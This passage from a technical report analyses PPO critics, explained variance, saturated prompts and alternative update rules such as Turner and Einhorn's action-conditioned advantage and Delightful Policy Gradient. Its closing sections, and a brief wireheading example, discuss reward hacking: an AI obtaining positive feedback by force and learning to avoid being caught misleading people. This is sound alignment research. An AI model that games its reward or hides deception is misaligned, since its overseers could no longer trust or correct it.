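The newer test matters because Qwen may have seen MATH-500 in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment that gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8 per cent. On a test free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the mechanism inside the network and links certain layers to a switch from reasoning to memorized answers. But it treats every question that the model got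 wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain, since the model could also have improved by reasoning better.

Chen and colleagues think neither clipping nor memorization is enough to explain the gains. They also found that making a policy more certain of its choices did not reliably improve accuracy. They suggest that the gains depend on how random rewards happen to be distributed across a model's right and wrong answers, which would favour stronger models. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

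## How far real critics are from full prediction, and what their errors do

On a saturated prompt, an exact critic predicts full reward, and every response gets an advantage of zero. Learned critics are rarely exact, so PPO can still change the policy in response to a reward that a better critic would have fully predicted. The effect depends on how large the critic's errors are and whether they follow a pattern.

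### Explained variance

Researchers often summarize a critic's accuracy as explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its estimates account for:

explained variance = 1 − variance of (return − estimate) ÷ variance of return

A critic scores 1 if its estimates match every return, and 0 if subtracting them leaves as much variation as subtracting a constant would. A negative score means that the advantages are noisier than they would be with a constant baseline. The score has no lower limit.

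Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, treat each return as the true value plus luck, and each estimate as the true value plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to the luck, the formula becomes:

explained variance = (variance of true values − variance of errors) ÷ (variance of true values + variance of luck)

The score is positive when the critic's errors vary less than the true values do. Even an exact critic scores below 1 if chance affects the outcome. Suppose the policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time on half of the prompts and 10 per cent of the time on the other half. The returns have a variance of 0.25, and differences between prompts account for 0.16 of it. A critic that knows each prompt's exact success rate, but nothing about the response, therefore scores 0.64 (this report's calculation).

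Explained variance is a poor measure of a critic's accuracy on saturated prompts. A critic whose estimates are all 0.1 too low gets the same score as an exact one, because a constant offset doesn't change the variance of the errors. If every response earns the same reward, the formula divides by zero. When rewards are nearly all the same, small errors lower the score sharply. For example, if the success rate is 0.99 on every prompt, a critic whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 scores about −1 (calculated for this report).

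### Untrained critics

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal. In an early run, policy updates began before the critic had any training. The critic's first score was −33.6, meaning that subtracting its estimates from the returns made them about 35 times as variable. The score was negative at 30 of the 58 recorded steps. For a later run, the team first trained the critic on a pool of 14,601 tasks. That critic's score never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

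This warm-up may not explain all of the improvement, because the two runs also used different tasks and rewards. The early run rewarded only complete solutions, while the later one gave a twentieth of a point for each automatic check the model's work passed. Some tasks had four checks and others more than thirty, so the critic could have predicted part of the variation in reward from the task alone.

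In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang, Shi and colleagues found that better prediction did not lead to better learning. When they raised the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's, explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11, but the policy earned no more reward. They concluded that the tasks and rewards were the problem. If nearly every attempt at a hard task earns zero reward, a critic can learn to predict zero, but its predictions can't show which attempts came closer to success.

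A bad enough critic can still do harm. Pan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps, during which the policy's gradients were unusually large and its success rate was low and unstable. Early training could be unstable for other reasons, so the group also added random noise to a fully trained critic in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. Performance fell as the noise increased and collapsed completely at a standard deviation of 10, though that is about 20 times a typical value in the game.

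Pan and colleagues then built a method, also called EVPO, that calculates explained variance for each group of responses to a prompt. It uses the critic when the score is positive and the group's average reward otherwise. The best validation success rates were as follows:

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop (simulated online shopping) | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
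| Mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

Switching at a score of zero also worked better than switching at −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 or 0.2. In three of the four tasks, EVPO relied on the critic more often as training went on, as expected if the critic was improving. But each success rate comes from only 32 problems, with 16 attempts per problem, so the differences in mathematics are weak evidence. The group proves that ideal switching gives advantages with no more variance than those of the better fixed method, but the bandit experiments showed that lower variance doesn't guarantee a better final policy.

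### Estimates that stay level when the chance of success jumps

A critic can have a high explained variance without identifying which part of a response decided the outcome. In the example with success rates of 90 and 10 per cent, the critic's explained variance is 0.64 even if its estimate never changes after the prompt.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that real critics behave somewhat like this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with PPO, then took 64 responses and had the policy finish each one 128 to 256 times from each of 19 points. They used the share of correct answers to estimate the true value at each point. This value often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points while the critic's estimate barely moved, which they call value flattening. During training, the critic became better at telling successful responses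 from failed ones, but its estimates varied less within each response.

They suggest two causes. One is that PPO, with the usual settings, trains the critic to predict the same final reward at every token. For a single response, the critic's average squared error then splits into two parts:

average of (estimate − reward)² = (average estimate − reward)² + variance of the estimates within the response

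The variance term penalizes any change in the estimate, but exact values still give the smallest error over many responses, so the penalty can't fully explain flat estimates. In the example about the capital of Australia, a critic that always estimates 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25 just after the policy names a city, compared with 0.09 (calculated here) for the exact critic. The penalty can therefore flatten estimates only if the critic has not learned to tell promising beginnings from unpromising ones.

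The other suggested cause makes that harder to learn. Neighbouring positions share nearly all their text, so the network represents them similarly. Correcting the estimate at one position therefore also shifts the estimates at nearby positions. Li and colleagues confirmed that the critic's gradients were more alike at positions closer together.

As a remedy, they trained the critic at only three or four widely spaced positions per response. The critic's error fell by 36 per cent at a point 30 per cent of the way through the response, by 11 per cent at 60 per cent, and by 21 per cent at 90 per cent. In the smaller of two models, the policy's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.6 per cent with ordinary PPO to 45.6 per cent. In the other, which has 8 billion parameters, it rose from 48.5 to 50.5 per cent. Training the critic at three random positions gave only 36.6 per cent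 in the smaller model. Since random positions reduce the number of penalized estimates just as much, the spacing seems to matter more than the number.

*TPPO* reports a stricter test of whether the critic's estimate moves in the right direction. It divides responses from Qwen3-8B-Base into segments and compares the change in the critic's estimate over each segment with the change in the sampled success rate. The PPO critic got the direction right 50.3 per cent of the time early in training and 45.9 per cent at the end, no better than chance. In the earlier example of a false claim that cut the chance of success by 0.99, the critic's estimate rose by 0.04.

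Noise in the sampled success rates doesn't explain this result well, although it would keep even an exact critic from scoring 100 per cent on the test. When the researchers froze the policy and counted only changes larger than one standard error, a standard critic still scored only 51.2 per cent. A TPPO critic, which builds its estimate by summing a contribution from each token, scored 53.9 per cent. That improvement is small compared with the gain in the policy's average accuracy on mathematics, which rose from 37.5 to 45.9 per cent. TPPO may also help in ways this test doesn't measure.

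Shan and colleagues trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, repeating the training ten times at each size. The larger critics had about the same error as the smaller ones, and the error varied widely between repetitions. They argue that a network which must produce its estimate in a single pass can't do enough sequential computation, however large it is. The theory behind this argument concerns worst cases, so it doesn't show that ordinary mathematics problems reach the limit.

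GenAC, an alternative to the standard critic, writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its mean squared error on held-out problems was 0.053, against 0.067 for a standard critic, which means typical errors of about 0.23 and 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. GenAC improved with size. It picked the better of two possible next steps 71 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the standard critic. After reinforcement training, the policy's average accuracy was 51.9 per cent with GenAC, 50.4 with a standard critic and 50.2 with GRPO. According to Shan and colleagues, GenAC needs about 2.1 times as much computation per training step as PPO.

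### Critics that expect too little or too much

A critic learns from past responses, so its estimates tend to lag behind a policy that is improving. Suppose the policy in the two-answer example now gives A, the correct answer, 99 per cent of the time, but the critic still estimates 0.9. The changes in the log-odds of A are (worked here, before multiplying by the learning rate):

| Critic's estimate | After A | After B | Average |
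|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (too low) | +0.001 | +0.891 | +0.0099 |
| 0.99 (exact) | +0.0001 | +0.9801 | +0.0099 |
| 1.1 (too high) | −0.001 | +1.089 | +0.0099 |

The average update is the same in every row, as the baseline theorem implies. But about 90% of ten-response batches contain no B. In those batches, GRPO makes no update from the reward, an exact critic makes a tiny one, and the lagging critic strengthens A ten times as much as the exact critic. A critic that overestimates the reward weakens A in the same batches, and the update from the rare B offsets this on average.

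If the prompt is fully saturated, there are no failures to learn from, and the critic's error only adds noise. Suppose the policy chooses equally often between two wordings of the correct answer, C and D, and the critic estimates 0.9. Every response gets an advantage of +0.1. Averaged over a batch, the change in the log-odds of C is:

critic's shortfall × (share of Cs in the batch − policy's probability of C)

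If seven responses out of ten are C, the log-odds of C rise by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.02, although C is no better than D. A critic that estimates 1.1 would lower them by 0.02. An underestimate therefore raises the probability of whichever response was drawn more often than expected, and an overestimate lowers it. Neither error favours C or D on average, because the next batch is as likely to contain too many Ds.

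These chance movements can accumulate. If the critic's estimate stayed at 0.9 for 100 batches, with a learning rate of 1, the probability of C would typically drift from 0.5 to about 0.54 or 0.46, by this report's calculation. For small updates, an overestimate of the same size causes about the same amount of drift. The direction of the error starts to matter only with larger updates, because low baselines can cause early commitment.

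The drift should slow as the critic catches up. Suppose the success rate rises by 0.001 at each training step, and the critic closes a tenth of the gap between its estimate and the success rate. The estimate settles about 0.01 below the success rate. Once the success rate stops rising, the gap falls below 0.001 within 22 steps (calculated for this report). A real critic uses the same weights for every prompt, so it may correct some prompts much more slowly than others. The critic tests above give no separate results for saturated prompts, so they don't show how long the lag lasts in practice.

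On a prompt where every response earns 1, a standard critic can overestimate the reward because its output has no upper limit, but a TPPO critic can't because its output always lies between 0 and 1.

When PPO takes several gradient steps on one batch, the cancellation is no longer exact. Li and colleagues point out that critic errors can then change the signs of advantages and determine which tokens PPO clips.

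### Errors that change within a response

A critic may also be too high at one point in a response and too low at another. When λ is 1, PPO compares the final reward with the estimate before each token, so these errors add noise but no bias. They can still distort the update from a single response. Suppose a solution has a 99 per cent chance of success until a false step reduces it to zero. With an exact critic, the false step gets an advantage of −0.99 and every later token gets zero. With a critic that stays at 0.5, every token gets −0.5. PPO with a flat critic thus resembles GRPO in giving every token in a response the same advantage.

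When λ is below 1, the errors can change the policy even on a saturated prompt. Suppose that every response earns 1, but the critic's estimate drops from 1.0 to 0.9 whenever the policy writes "Wait", and returns to 1.0 twenty tokens later. The advantage of "Wait" is (worked here):

| λ | Advantage of "Wait" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.064 |
| 0 | −0.1 |

With λ at 0.95 or 0, PPO makes the policy less likely to write "Wait", even though the word never affects the reward. The bias grows with the distance between the critic's mistake and its correction, because PPO gives less weight to later corrections. At λ = 0.95, the bias would be only −0.005 if the estimate recovered at the next token.

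This example assumes that the critic makes the same mistake every time. The direction test in *TPPO* doesn't establish that, since a critic with unrelated errors could be right half the time too. But unrelated errors would largely average out, whereas a repeated error pushes the policy in one direction until the critic corrects it.

### Normalized advantages

Some versions of PPO normalize advantages across a batch by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps the size of the updates steady when the scale of the rewards changes, but it can enlarge the critic's errors.

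Suppose a batch has equal numbers of responses to two saturated prompts, every response earns 1, and the critic estimates 0.99 for one prompt and 0.97 for the other. The advantages are +0.01 and +0.03, with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so normalization turns them into −1 and +1. A perfect response to the first prompt now gets about the same advantage as a failure would have had before normalization. Within each prompt, the average update is still zero, but the noise is 100 times larger for the first prompt and about 33 times larger for the second.

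Subtracting the average advantage helps if the critic is behind by the same amount everywhere, because it removes the shared error. But dividing by a very small standard deviation greatly enlarges the errors that remain. If a tenth of the responses had real advantages of +0.5 or −0.5, the standard deviation would be about 0.16, and the division would enlarge those errors only about sixfold. Normalization is therefore riskiest when nearly the whole batch is saturated, which is also when the Adam optimizer can enlarge tiny gradients.

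Yang, Shi and colleagues avoided normalization for another reason. Their reward counted how many checks a solution passed, and they did not want rescaling to remove the differences between tasks that this count was meant to preserve.

### Adding zeros to solved groups

*Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a GRPO experiment that deliberately gave saturated prompts positive advantages. The experiment started with about 4,300 MATH problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts, and added two or three imaginary responses with a reward of zero when calculating a group's average and standard deviation. If all eight real responses are correct, adding two zeros gives each an advantage of about +0.5, and adding three gives about +0.61 (calculated for this report). Every correct response gets the same positive advantage, as it does with a lagging critic.

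They compared this method, called zero-padding, with one that supplies real mistakes. In the second method, the policy receives an instruction to write wrong solutions, and two of these take the place of ordinary responses in each group of eight. The average scores on eight tests of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following were:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
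| Standard GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Two added zeros | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| Three added zeros | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| Two wrong solutions | 31.53 | 41.22 |

In the larger model, both versions of zero-padding did worse than standard GRPO, and adding two zeros left the model worse than before training. In the smaller model, both did slightly better than GRPO, so zero-padding isn't always harmful. The scores also don't follow the size of the advantage in any simple way, because adding three zeros produces larger advantages than adding two but led to better scores in both models.

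The wrong solutions helped both models, though they didn't give correct responses a much larger advantage than imaginary zeros did. In a group with six correct and two wrong responses, each correct one gets about +0.58, which is between the values for two and three added zeros. But each wrong one gets about −1.73, so the update makes those particular mistakes less likely (calculated for this report). The added zeros have no text, so the policy can't learn from them what to avoid.

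Standard GRPO improved the larger model by about three points even though the training set contained only "solved" problems, presumably because the model still occasionally failed some of them.

A model can also learn something unhelpful from nonzero advantages. Yang, Wang and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that differed from the other responses in the group, so correct answers no longer all earned the same reward. The larger model's average fell to 35.11, below its score before training. Adding scores from a general reward model instead raised it to 40.24. Both changes gave GRPO reward differences to learn from, but unusual reasoning was apparently not a reliable sign of good reasoning.

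## Update rules under which a predicted reward does stop teaching

An ordinary critic predicts the average reward over everything the policy might choose next, so even when that prediction is perfect, better answers earn more than predicted and worse ones earn less. In June 2023, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn's post *mode collapse in rl may be fueled by the update equation* proposed removing this difference by subtracting the reward expected from the particular action the policy chose. Once the critic predicts each action's reward correctly, the policy stops changing. Turner wanted to imitate the reward prediction error of animal learning, and this rule resembles it much more closely than PPO does.

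Turner and Einhorn see this as the purpose of the rule. They object that ordinary training can strengthen the same phrase without limit based on one kind of reward. They thought this might contribute to mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same response every time even though others would be acceptable.

### A finite amount of reinforcement

The new error differs from PPO's only in its last term:

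action-conditioned error = reward received + value now expected − value expected from the chosen action

In the post's first example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding", which earns 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The model gives each word a score, called a logit, and chooses words with probabilities proportional to e^score. All scores and estimates start at 0. After each try, the rule adds the error to the chosen word's score, and the critic replaces its old estimate with the reward it has just received. Four tries give these results:

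| Word chosen | Ordinary error | Probability of "wedding" afterwards | Action-conditioned error | Probability of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | +1 | 73% | +1 | 73% |
| party | −0.5 | 82% | +0.5 | 62% |
| party | 0 | 82% | 0 | 62% |
| wedding | +0.5 | 88% | 0 | 62% |

The ordinary critic has one estimate for both words. After "wedding", the estimate is 1, so if "party" comes next, its reward is below the estimate and its score falls. After "party", the estimate is 0.5, so the reward for the next "wedding" is above it and the score for "wedding" rises. This can continue indefinitely, with the probability of "wedding" approaching 100 per cent. The action-conditioned critic has a separate estimate for each word, so each word's score rises by the amount of its reward and then stops changing.

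A second example gives pizza a reward of 10 and cookies a reward of 11. Ordinary training produces a policy that almost always chooses cookies, although the two rewards are nearly equal. The action-conditioned rule produces a policy that chooses pizza 27 per cent of the time and cookies 73 per cent, because a difference of 1 in the scores gives odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. These percentages assume that the policy started with no preference. If a pretrained model preferred pizza by nine to one, it would still choose pizza 77 per cent of the time after training with this rule (calculated for this report).

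The amount of reinforcement also depends on the critic. Suppose the critic moves its estimate by only a fraction of each error. The score moves by the whole error, so it gains more than the estimate does. By the time the critic predicts the reward exactly, the score has changed by (worked here):

total change = (reward − critic's first estimate) ÷ critic's learning rate

With a learning rate of 0.1, the wedding example ends at 99.3 per cent instead of 62. Under the action-conditioned rule, if the critic's first estimates are right, the total change is zero and the policy learns nothing. Training the critic before the policy could therefore prevent the policy from learning anything from the reward. Ordinary PPO does not have this problem, and training the critic first can help it.

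The scale of the rewards also matters. With rewards of 100 and 110 instead of 10 and 11, the policy would choose cookies 99.995 per cent of the time (calculated for this report). This weakens the post's claim about wireheading, where an agent takes control of its own reward signal. In the post's example, pizza has a reward of 10 and wireheading has a reward of 100, and the policy is said to end at 0.02 per cent pizza. Under the post's own formula, a difference of 90 makes the probability of pizza less than one in 10³⁹. The score for wireheading does stay finite, but the policy's choices would look the same as if it were infinite.

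The examples also simplify the policy update by adding the whole error to the chosen word's score. A policy gradient instead multiplies the error by a direction that depends on the current probabilities. For a policy with one adjustable weight, the log-odds of "wedding", the reinforcement remains finite, but the end point depends on which word the policy tries first as well as on the rewards. With a learning rate of 1 for both networks, the policy ends at 55 per cent if it tries "wedding" first and at 58 per cent if it tries "party" first (calculated for this report).

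Turner and Einhorn hoped that their rule might reduce the need for a KL penalty. In the simplified version, the rule and the penalty lead to the same policy. The best policy under a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its probability in the reference model times e^(reward ÷ β). With β equal to 1, this gives the same 27 per cent for pizza and 73 per cent for cookies, whatever the critic first predicted.

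However, a KL penalty doesn't guarantee variety in practice. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports that the target policy itself tends to concentrate on a few responses when the penalty is weak or when all correct answers earn the same reward. At a β of 0.001, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the lower-reward one by e¹⁰⁰⁰. Equal rewards leave the odds between responses as they were in the reference model, so a correct answer that was rare before training stays rare compared with the common correct ones.

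### The prisoner's dilemma experiment

Einhorn tested the rule on a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had three layers and a vocabulary of two tokens, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect". The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent's move was its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
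|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 2 |
| Defect | −1.76 | −0.74 |

Defecting always gives a higher immediate reward, but it makes the next game worse. When later rewards are discounted, the best strategy is to alternate between the two moves.

With PPO, the model learned to alternate almost immediately and then almost always alternated. With the action-conditioned error, it also alternated with high probability at first, but later drifted back towards a mixture of strategies. Across Turner and Einhorn's ten trials, the average probability of alternating rose above 90 per cent, then fell to roughly 70 per cent over 10,000 epochs, or rounds of training. The trials varied, but none settled on a single strategy.

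The experiment confirmed that the rule can avoid collapse, but did not confirm that it produces the policy the theory predicts. The policy may have been moving slowly towards the probabilities that the returns imply, or towards choosing every strategy equally often. After a trial with different rewards, Turner and Einhorn leaned towards the second possibility, which would mean the policy was losing what the rewards had taught it. The results also depended on details such as whether they normalized the advantages.

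The drift may occur because the action-conditioned rule doesn't correct lapses from a good strategy, though the experiment didn't test this. In PPO, a lapse earns less than the critic predicted, so the update corrects it. Under the action-conditioned rule, an accurate critic predicts exactly what the lapse earns, so the error is zero and there is no correction. Small errors in the critic can then gradually move the policy, with nothing to reverse the change.

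There is no result for a real language model. Turner and Einhorn planned to compare the two rules on pretrained models playing text adventure games, but the models never learned to play.

When Turner drafted the post, he blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for mode collapse in language models, the problem the rule was meant to solve. In a footnote, he writes that later evidence made him think RLHF was less responsible, though he stands by the analysis under its assumptions. Others still link the two. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes a severe loss of diversity as a side effect of training on human preferences.

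### Oscillation, exploration and near-certain choices

One commenter on the post argued that the definition of the advantage is sound, and that the critic's estimate in the wedding example jumps between 1 and 0.5 because its learning rate is 1. A constant learning rate can keep an estimate from settling. The commenter also argued that oscillation doesn't cause mode collapse. Turner replied that his rule converges even with a constant learning rate, so in this example the oscillation did cause the collapse.

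A calculation made for this report supports the commenter. If p is the probability of "wedding", a perfect critic always predicts 0.5 + 0.5p. "Wedding" then gets an error of 0.5(1 − p), and "party" gets −0.5p. On average, the log-odds of "wedding" rise by p(1 − p) per try. The oscillating critic predicts whatever the last try earned, which changes the individual errors, but for a given p the average rise is the same. Turner's main complaint about the ordinary rule still holds, because the probability of "wedding" climbs towards 100 per cent with or without oscillation.

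The same commenter thought the deeper problem was exploration. A learner that updates only on what it has tried may settle on an action before it has found the best one. The textbook requirement is to keep trying every action indefinitely while gradually favouring the best one. Researchers encourage this in many ways, including entropy bonuses and estimates of how uncertain each action's value is.

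The post gives an example in which exploration matters. Suppose a developer wants the model to talk about a party at one particular restaurant and offers a reward of 2 for it. The model has to write "party" before it can name the restaurant, but ordinary training makes "party" less likely whenever it earns less than "wedding", so the model may never discover the larger reward. The action-conditioned rule makes "party" more likely at first, which gives the model more chances to find that reward.

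Exploration can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because perfect exploration would only make the ordinary policy more certain to choose the best action. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward causes collapse even with perfect exploration. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it, so that common outcomes don't get extra reinforcement for being common. The policy's final probabilities are then proportional to the rewards, which gives 48 per cent pizza and 52 per cent cookies (this report's calculation). This method limits collapse by explicitly changing the objective, and it doesn't depend on how quickly a critic learns.

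Another objection is that some choices should be nearly certain. The first commenter said that, given a choice between ice cream and a slap in the face, he would regret any policy that still sometimes chose the slap. Another commenter imagined a warehouse robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for an action that might injure a coworker. If both actions started with equal scores, the action-conditioned rule would give the dangerous one a probability of about one in 24,000. By this report's calculation, a robot that made this choice 1,000 times a day would choose the dangerous action about once every 24 days. A larger penalty would lower the risk, but the developer would have to set every reward according to how often each mistake is tolerable, whereas a policy that maximizes average reward only requires the better action to earn more.

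Turner answered the first version of this objection by arguing that rewards serve to shape the computations a model uses to make decisions, not to indicate which action is best, and that a good line of reasoning doesn't need endless reinforcement. That may be true of a model whose reasoning rules out the harmful action. But the simple examples involve no reasoning, so the rewards produce only the final probabilities.

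### The missing correction

Researchers used action-dependent baselines before Turner, but for a different purpose. They wanted less noisy updates with the same average. The usual theorem about baselines doesn't cover a prediction that changes with the chosen action, so they added a correction:

average update = average of [(reward − prediction for the action) × ∇ log π(action)] + ∇(average prediction)

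The last term measures how the average of the critic's predictions changes when the policy shifts probability from one action to another, with the predictions themselves held fixed. If the critic predicts a higher reward for A than for B, this term pushes the policy towards A.

In the two-answer example with p = 0.8, the ordinary average update to the log-odds of A is p(1 − p) = 0.16. Suppose the critic predicts 0.6 after A and 0 after B. The first term uses the unpredicted 0.4 of A's reward and contributes 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.064. The correction contributes the other 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. If the critic predicts 1 after A, the first term is zero and the correction contributes the whole 0.16. As the critic improves, the correction makes up more of the update, but the total stays the same.

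The action-conditioned rule has no second term, so it trains the policy only on the part of the reward that the critic hasn't yet predicted. This changes the objective, because an action with a small reward that exceeds the critic's prediction can get more reinforcement than one that reliably earns a large reward.

In a language model, the missing term would also affect how credit reaches earlier tokens. In the example about the capital of Australia, "Canberra" raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, so its error in PPO is +0.4. The action-conditioned error is zero because the expected value of choosing "Canberra" is already 0.9. The reward could teach the policy which city to name only while the critic's estimate for choosing "Canberra" was below its estimate just after the word.

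*Q-Prop* (Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2016) included the correction. Gu and colleagues worked on simulated robots, whose actions are continuous, such as the force at a joint. They approximated the critic by a straight line around the policy's average action so that they could calculate the average prediction exactly. The critic could learn from old data, while they measured the remaining error on fresh attempts. In principle, the average update would be right even with a poor critic. Q-Prop needed substantially less data than trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, which Gu and colleagues attributed to less noisy updates.

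Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) found a different reason in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*. They split the noise in an update into three parts, caused by chance in the situations the policy meets, the action it chooses, and what happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the second part, and a perfect one removes it. When they used the full reward on simulated walking and running tasks, that part was already small compared with the noise from later events. With generalized advantage estimation, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped. But the learned ones reduced noise no more than ordinary baselines did, and improving the ordinary critic looked likely to help more.

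Tucker and colleagues then examined the Q-Prop code. It divided the first term of the update by the standard deviation of its errors but left the correction unscaled, so the two no longer added up to the right average. When they rescaled both terms equally, Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO. The mismatched version did better than both on two robot tasks, and all three were nearly equal on a simple pole-balancing task. Q-Prop's success had therefore come from a biased update. The action-conditioned rule leaves the correction out completely, which is a much larger change, so this result doesn't show that the rule would help too.

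The tests covered robots whose individual movements seldom decide the outcome. Tucker and colleagues expected action-dependent baselines to be more useful where a single action can cause a large loss, such as a step off a cliff. A false claim in a mathematical solution may be similar, but their experiments don't show whether a language model's critic could learn a baseline good enough to help.

They also describe how an ordinary critic can accidentally stop the policy from learning. If a developer trains the critic on a batch before subtracting its estimates from that batch's rewards, a powerful network may have memorized the rewards, and the learning signal can fall to zero. Language models seem especially prone to this problem because a long response is usually unique, and its opening words may be enough to identify its reward. PPO avoids the problem by calculating the advantages before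 it trains the critic on the batch.

### Learning according to how surprising the action was

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, also changes the average update on purpose, but keeps the ordinary advantage. The method multiplies each update by a number between 0 and 1, which he calls a gate:

gate = sigmoid(advantage × surprisal)

The surprisal is −log of the probability that the policy gave the chosen action, so it is large for unlikely actions. The sigmoid maps large positive numbers to values near 1, large negative numbers to values near 0, and 0 to one half. The gate therefore keeps nearly all of the update for an unlikely action that turns out well and removes most of it for one that turns out badly. For likely actions, the gate stays near one half.

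The surprise here concerns the policy's choice, not the reward. An exact critic therefore doesn't stop the policy from learning, but the gate greatly changes how much the policy learns at different stages. In the two-answer example with a perfect critic, the average updates to the log-odds of A are (worked here):

| Probability of A | Ordinary update | With the gate | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
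| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0097 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 | 1.5% |

The gate preserves nearly everything the policy learns from a rare correct answer, but removes most of what it would learn from a rare wrong one. On prompts the policy usually gets right, those rare failures supply nearly all the learning, so the policy would approach certainty much more slowly.

Osband considers this a good trade because a policy already avoids its rare mistakes and can still improve on many other prompts. He argues that ordinary updates favour prompts the policy has nearly mastered, because they weight the direction for the right answer by that answer's probability. But in the two-answer example, the ordinary update shrinks as the policy nears certainty, even though this weight rises, so the gate strengthens a tendency the ordinary update already has.

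The experiments are encouraging, though small by the standards of language models. In one, a network guessed handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and was told only whether each guess was right. The gate closed about half the gap between ordinary policy gradients and training on the correct labels. The advantage remained when the network made many guesses per image, so lower noise can't explain all of it. In another task, small transformers learned to reverse sequences of tokens. The gated method made fewer errors than PPO and two other methods, and its lead grew with longer sequences and larger vocabularies. Osband leaves open whether it would help in large-scale training from human feedback.

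*Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) describes the rule as "deliberately biased" because it doesn't estimate the ordinary policy gradient. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) prove that a limiting version, which ignores every action with a negative advantage, still reaches the best policy when each action in each situation has its own weight. The action-conditioned rule instead stops at a mixture, even with unlimited exploration.

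The same paper shows how the gate can help a policy stop favouring a bad action. In its example, three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts by choosing the worst 94 per cent of the time. Ordinary updates, calculated exactly, took more than 7,000 steps to move the policy away from the wrong choice, while the gated rule was much faster. The proof doesn't hold when different situations share weights, as they do in a language model. Mei and Osband construct a case in which the gated rule settles on a mixture of actions that isn't the best policy. However, a neural network trained on MNIST still recovered from bad starting points faster with the gate.

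### Whether learning from a reward should end

The argument for limiting reinforcement is that the reward may be wrong. If a developer mistakenly rewards a behaviour that the policy finds easily, ordinary training will keep strengthening it. Turner gives the example of a model that earns a high reward whenever it writes "I went to the barn". Under his rule, the critic soon learns to expect the reward, and the phrase gets no further reinforcement.

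He also notes that, even under this rule, if the model earns rewards for many different sentences about barns, some will remain hard to predict, and the critic's errors will keep reinforcing the topic. A mistake in the reward would then do the most damage where the critic predicts it least accurately. The rule can't distinguish a mistaken reward from a sound one, so it would also stop reinforcing a useful behaviour as soon as the critic could predict its reward.

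Turner also suggests, as speculation, that a less collapsed policy might keep a wider range of motivations, possibly including concern for people. The prisoner's dilemma experiment measured only the variety of a model's moves, which is weak evidence about its motives.

Steven Byrnes weighs a related choice in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) for a hypothetical "brain-like" AI that makes plans and chooses between them according to learned desires. One algorithm teaches the AI how the world works, and another adjusts its desires to predict reward. The second acts as a critic, but its estimates guide the AI's actions directly, whereas the critic in PPO affects only training.

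Because of this difference, an accurate critic in PPO need not mean that the language model's policy has learned the reward's goal, whereas more accurate prediction in Byrnes's AI means that its desires match the reward more closely, including the reward's mistakes. For example, an AI rewarded for positive human feedback might discover that it can obtain the feedback by force. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, because continued learning has shaped the AI's desires too closely to a flawed reward.

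Stopping earlier brings other dangers. The AI would keep whatever desires it had at the time, which might depend on the order of its experiences or even on chance. It might also apply them badly in new circumstances. A concept such as "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations, and new technology could create situations in which those associations conflict. People can then consult their moral reactions again, but an AI whose desires are no longer changed by reward would have to extend the old concept without that guidance.

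Byrnes doubts that a fixed stopping time would work, because it assumes that the AI learns the intended desire before the unwanted one. An AI that misleads someone and gets caught sees that the person is annoyed, so it may learn not to get caught before it learns not to mislead. Stopping early would then preserve the unwanted desire to avoid getting caught.

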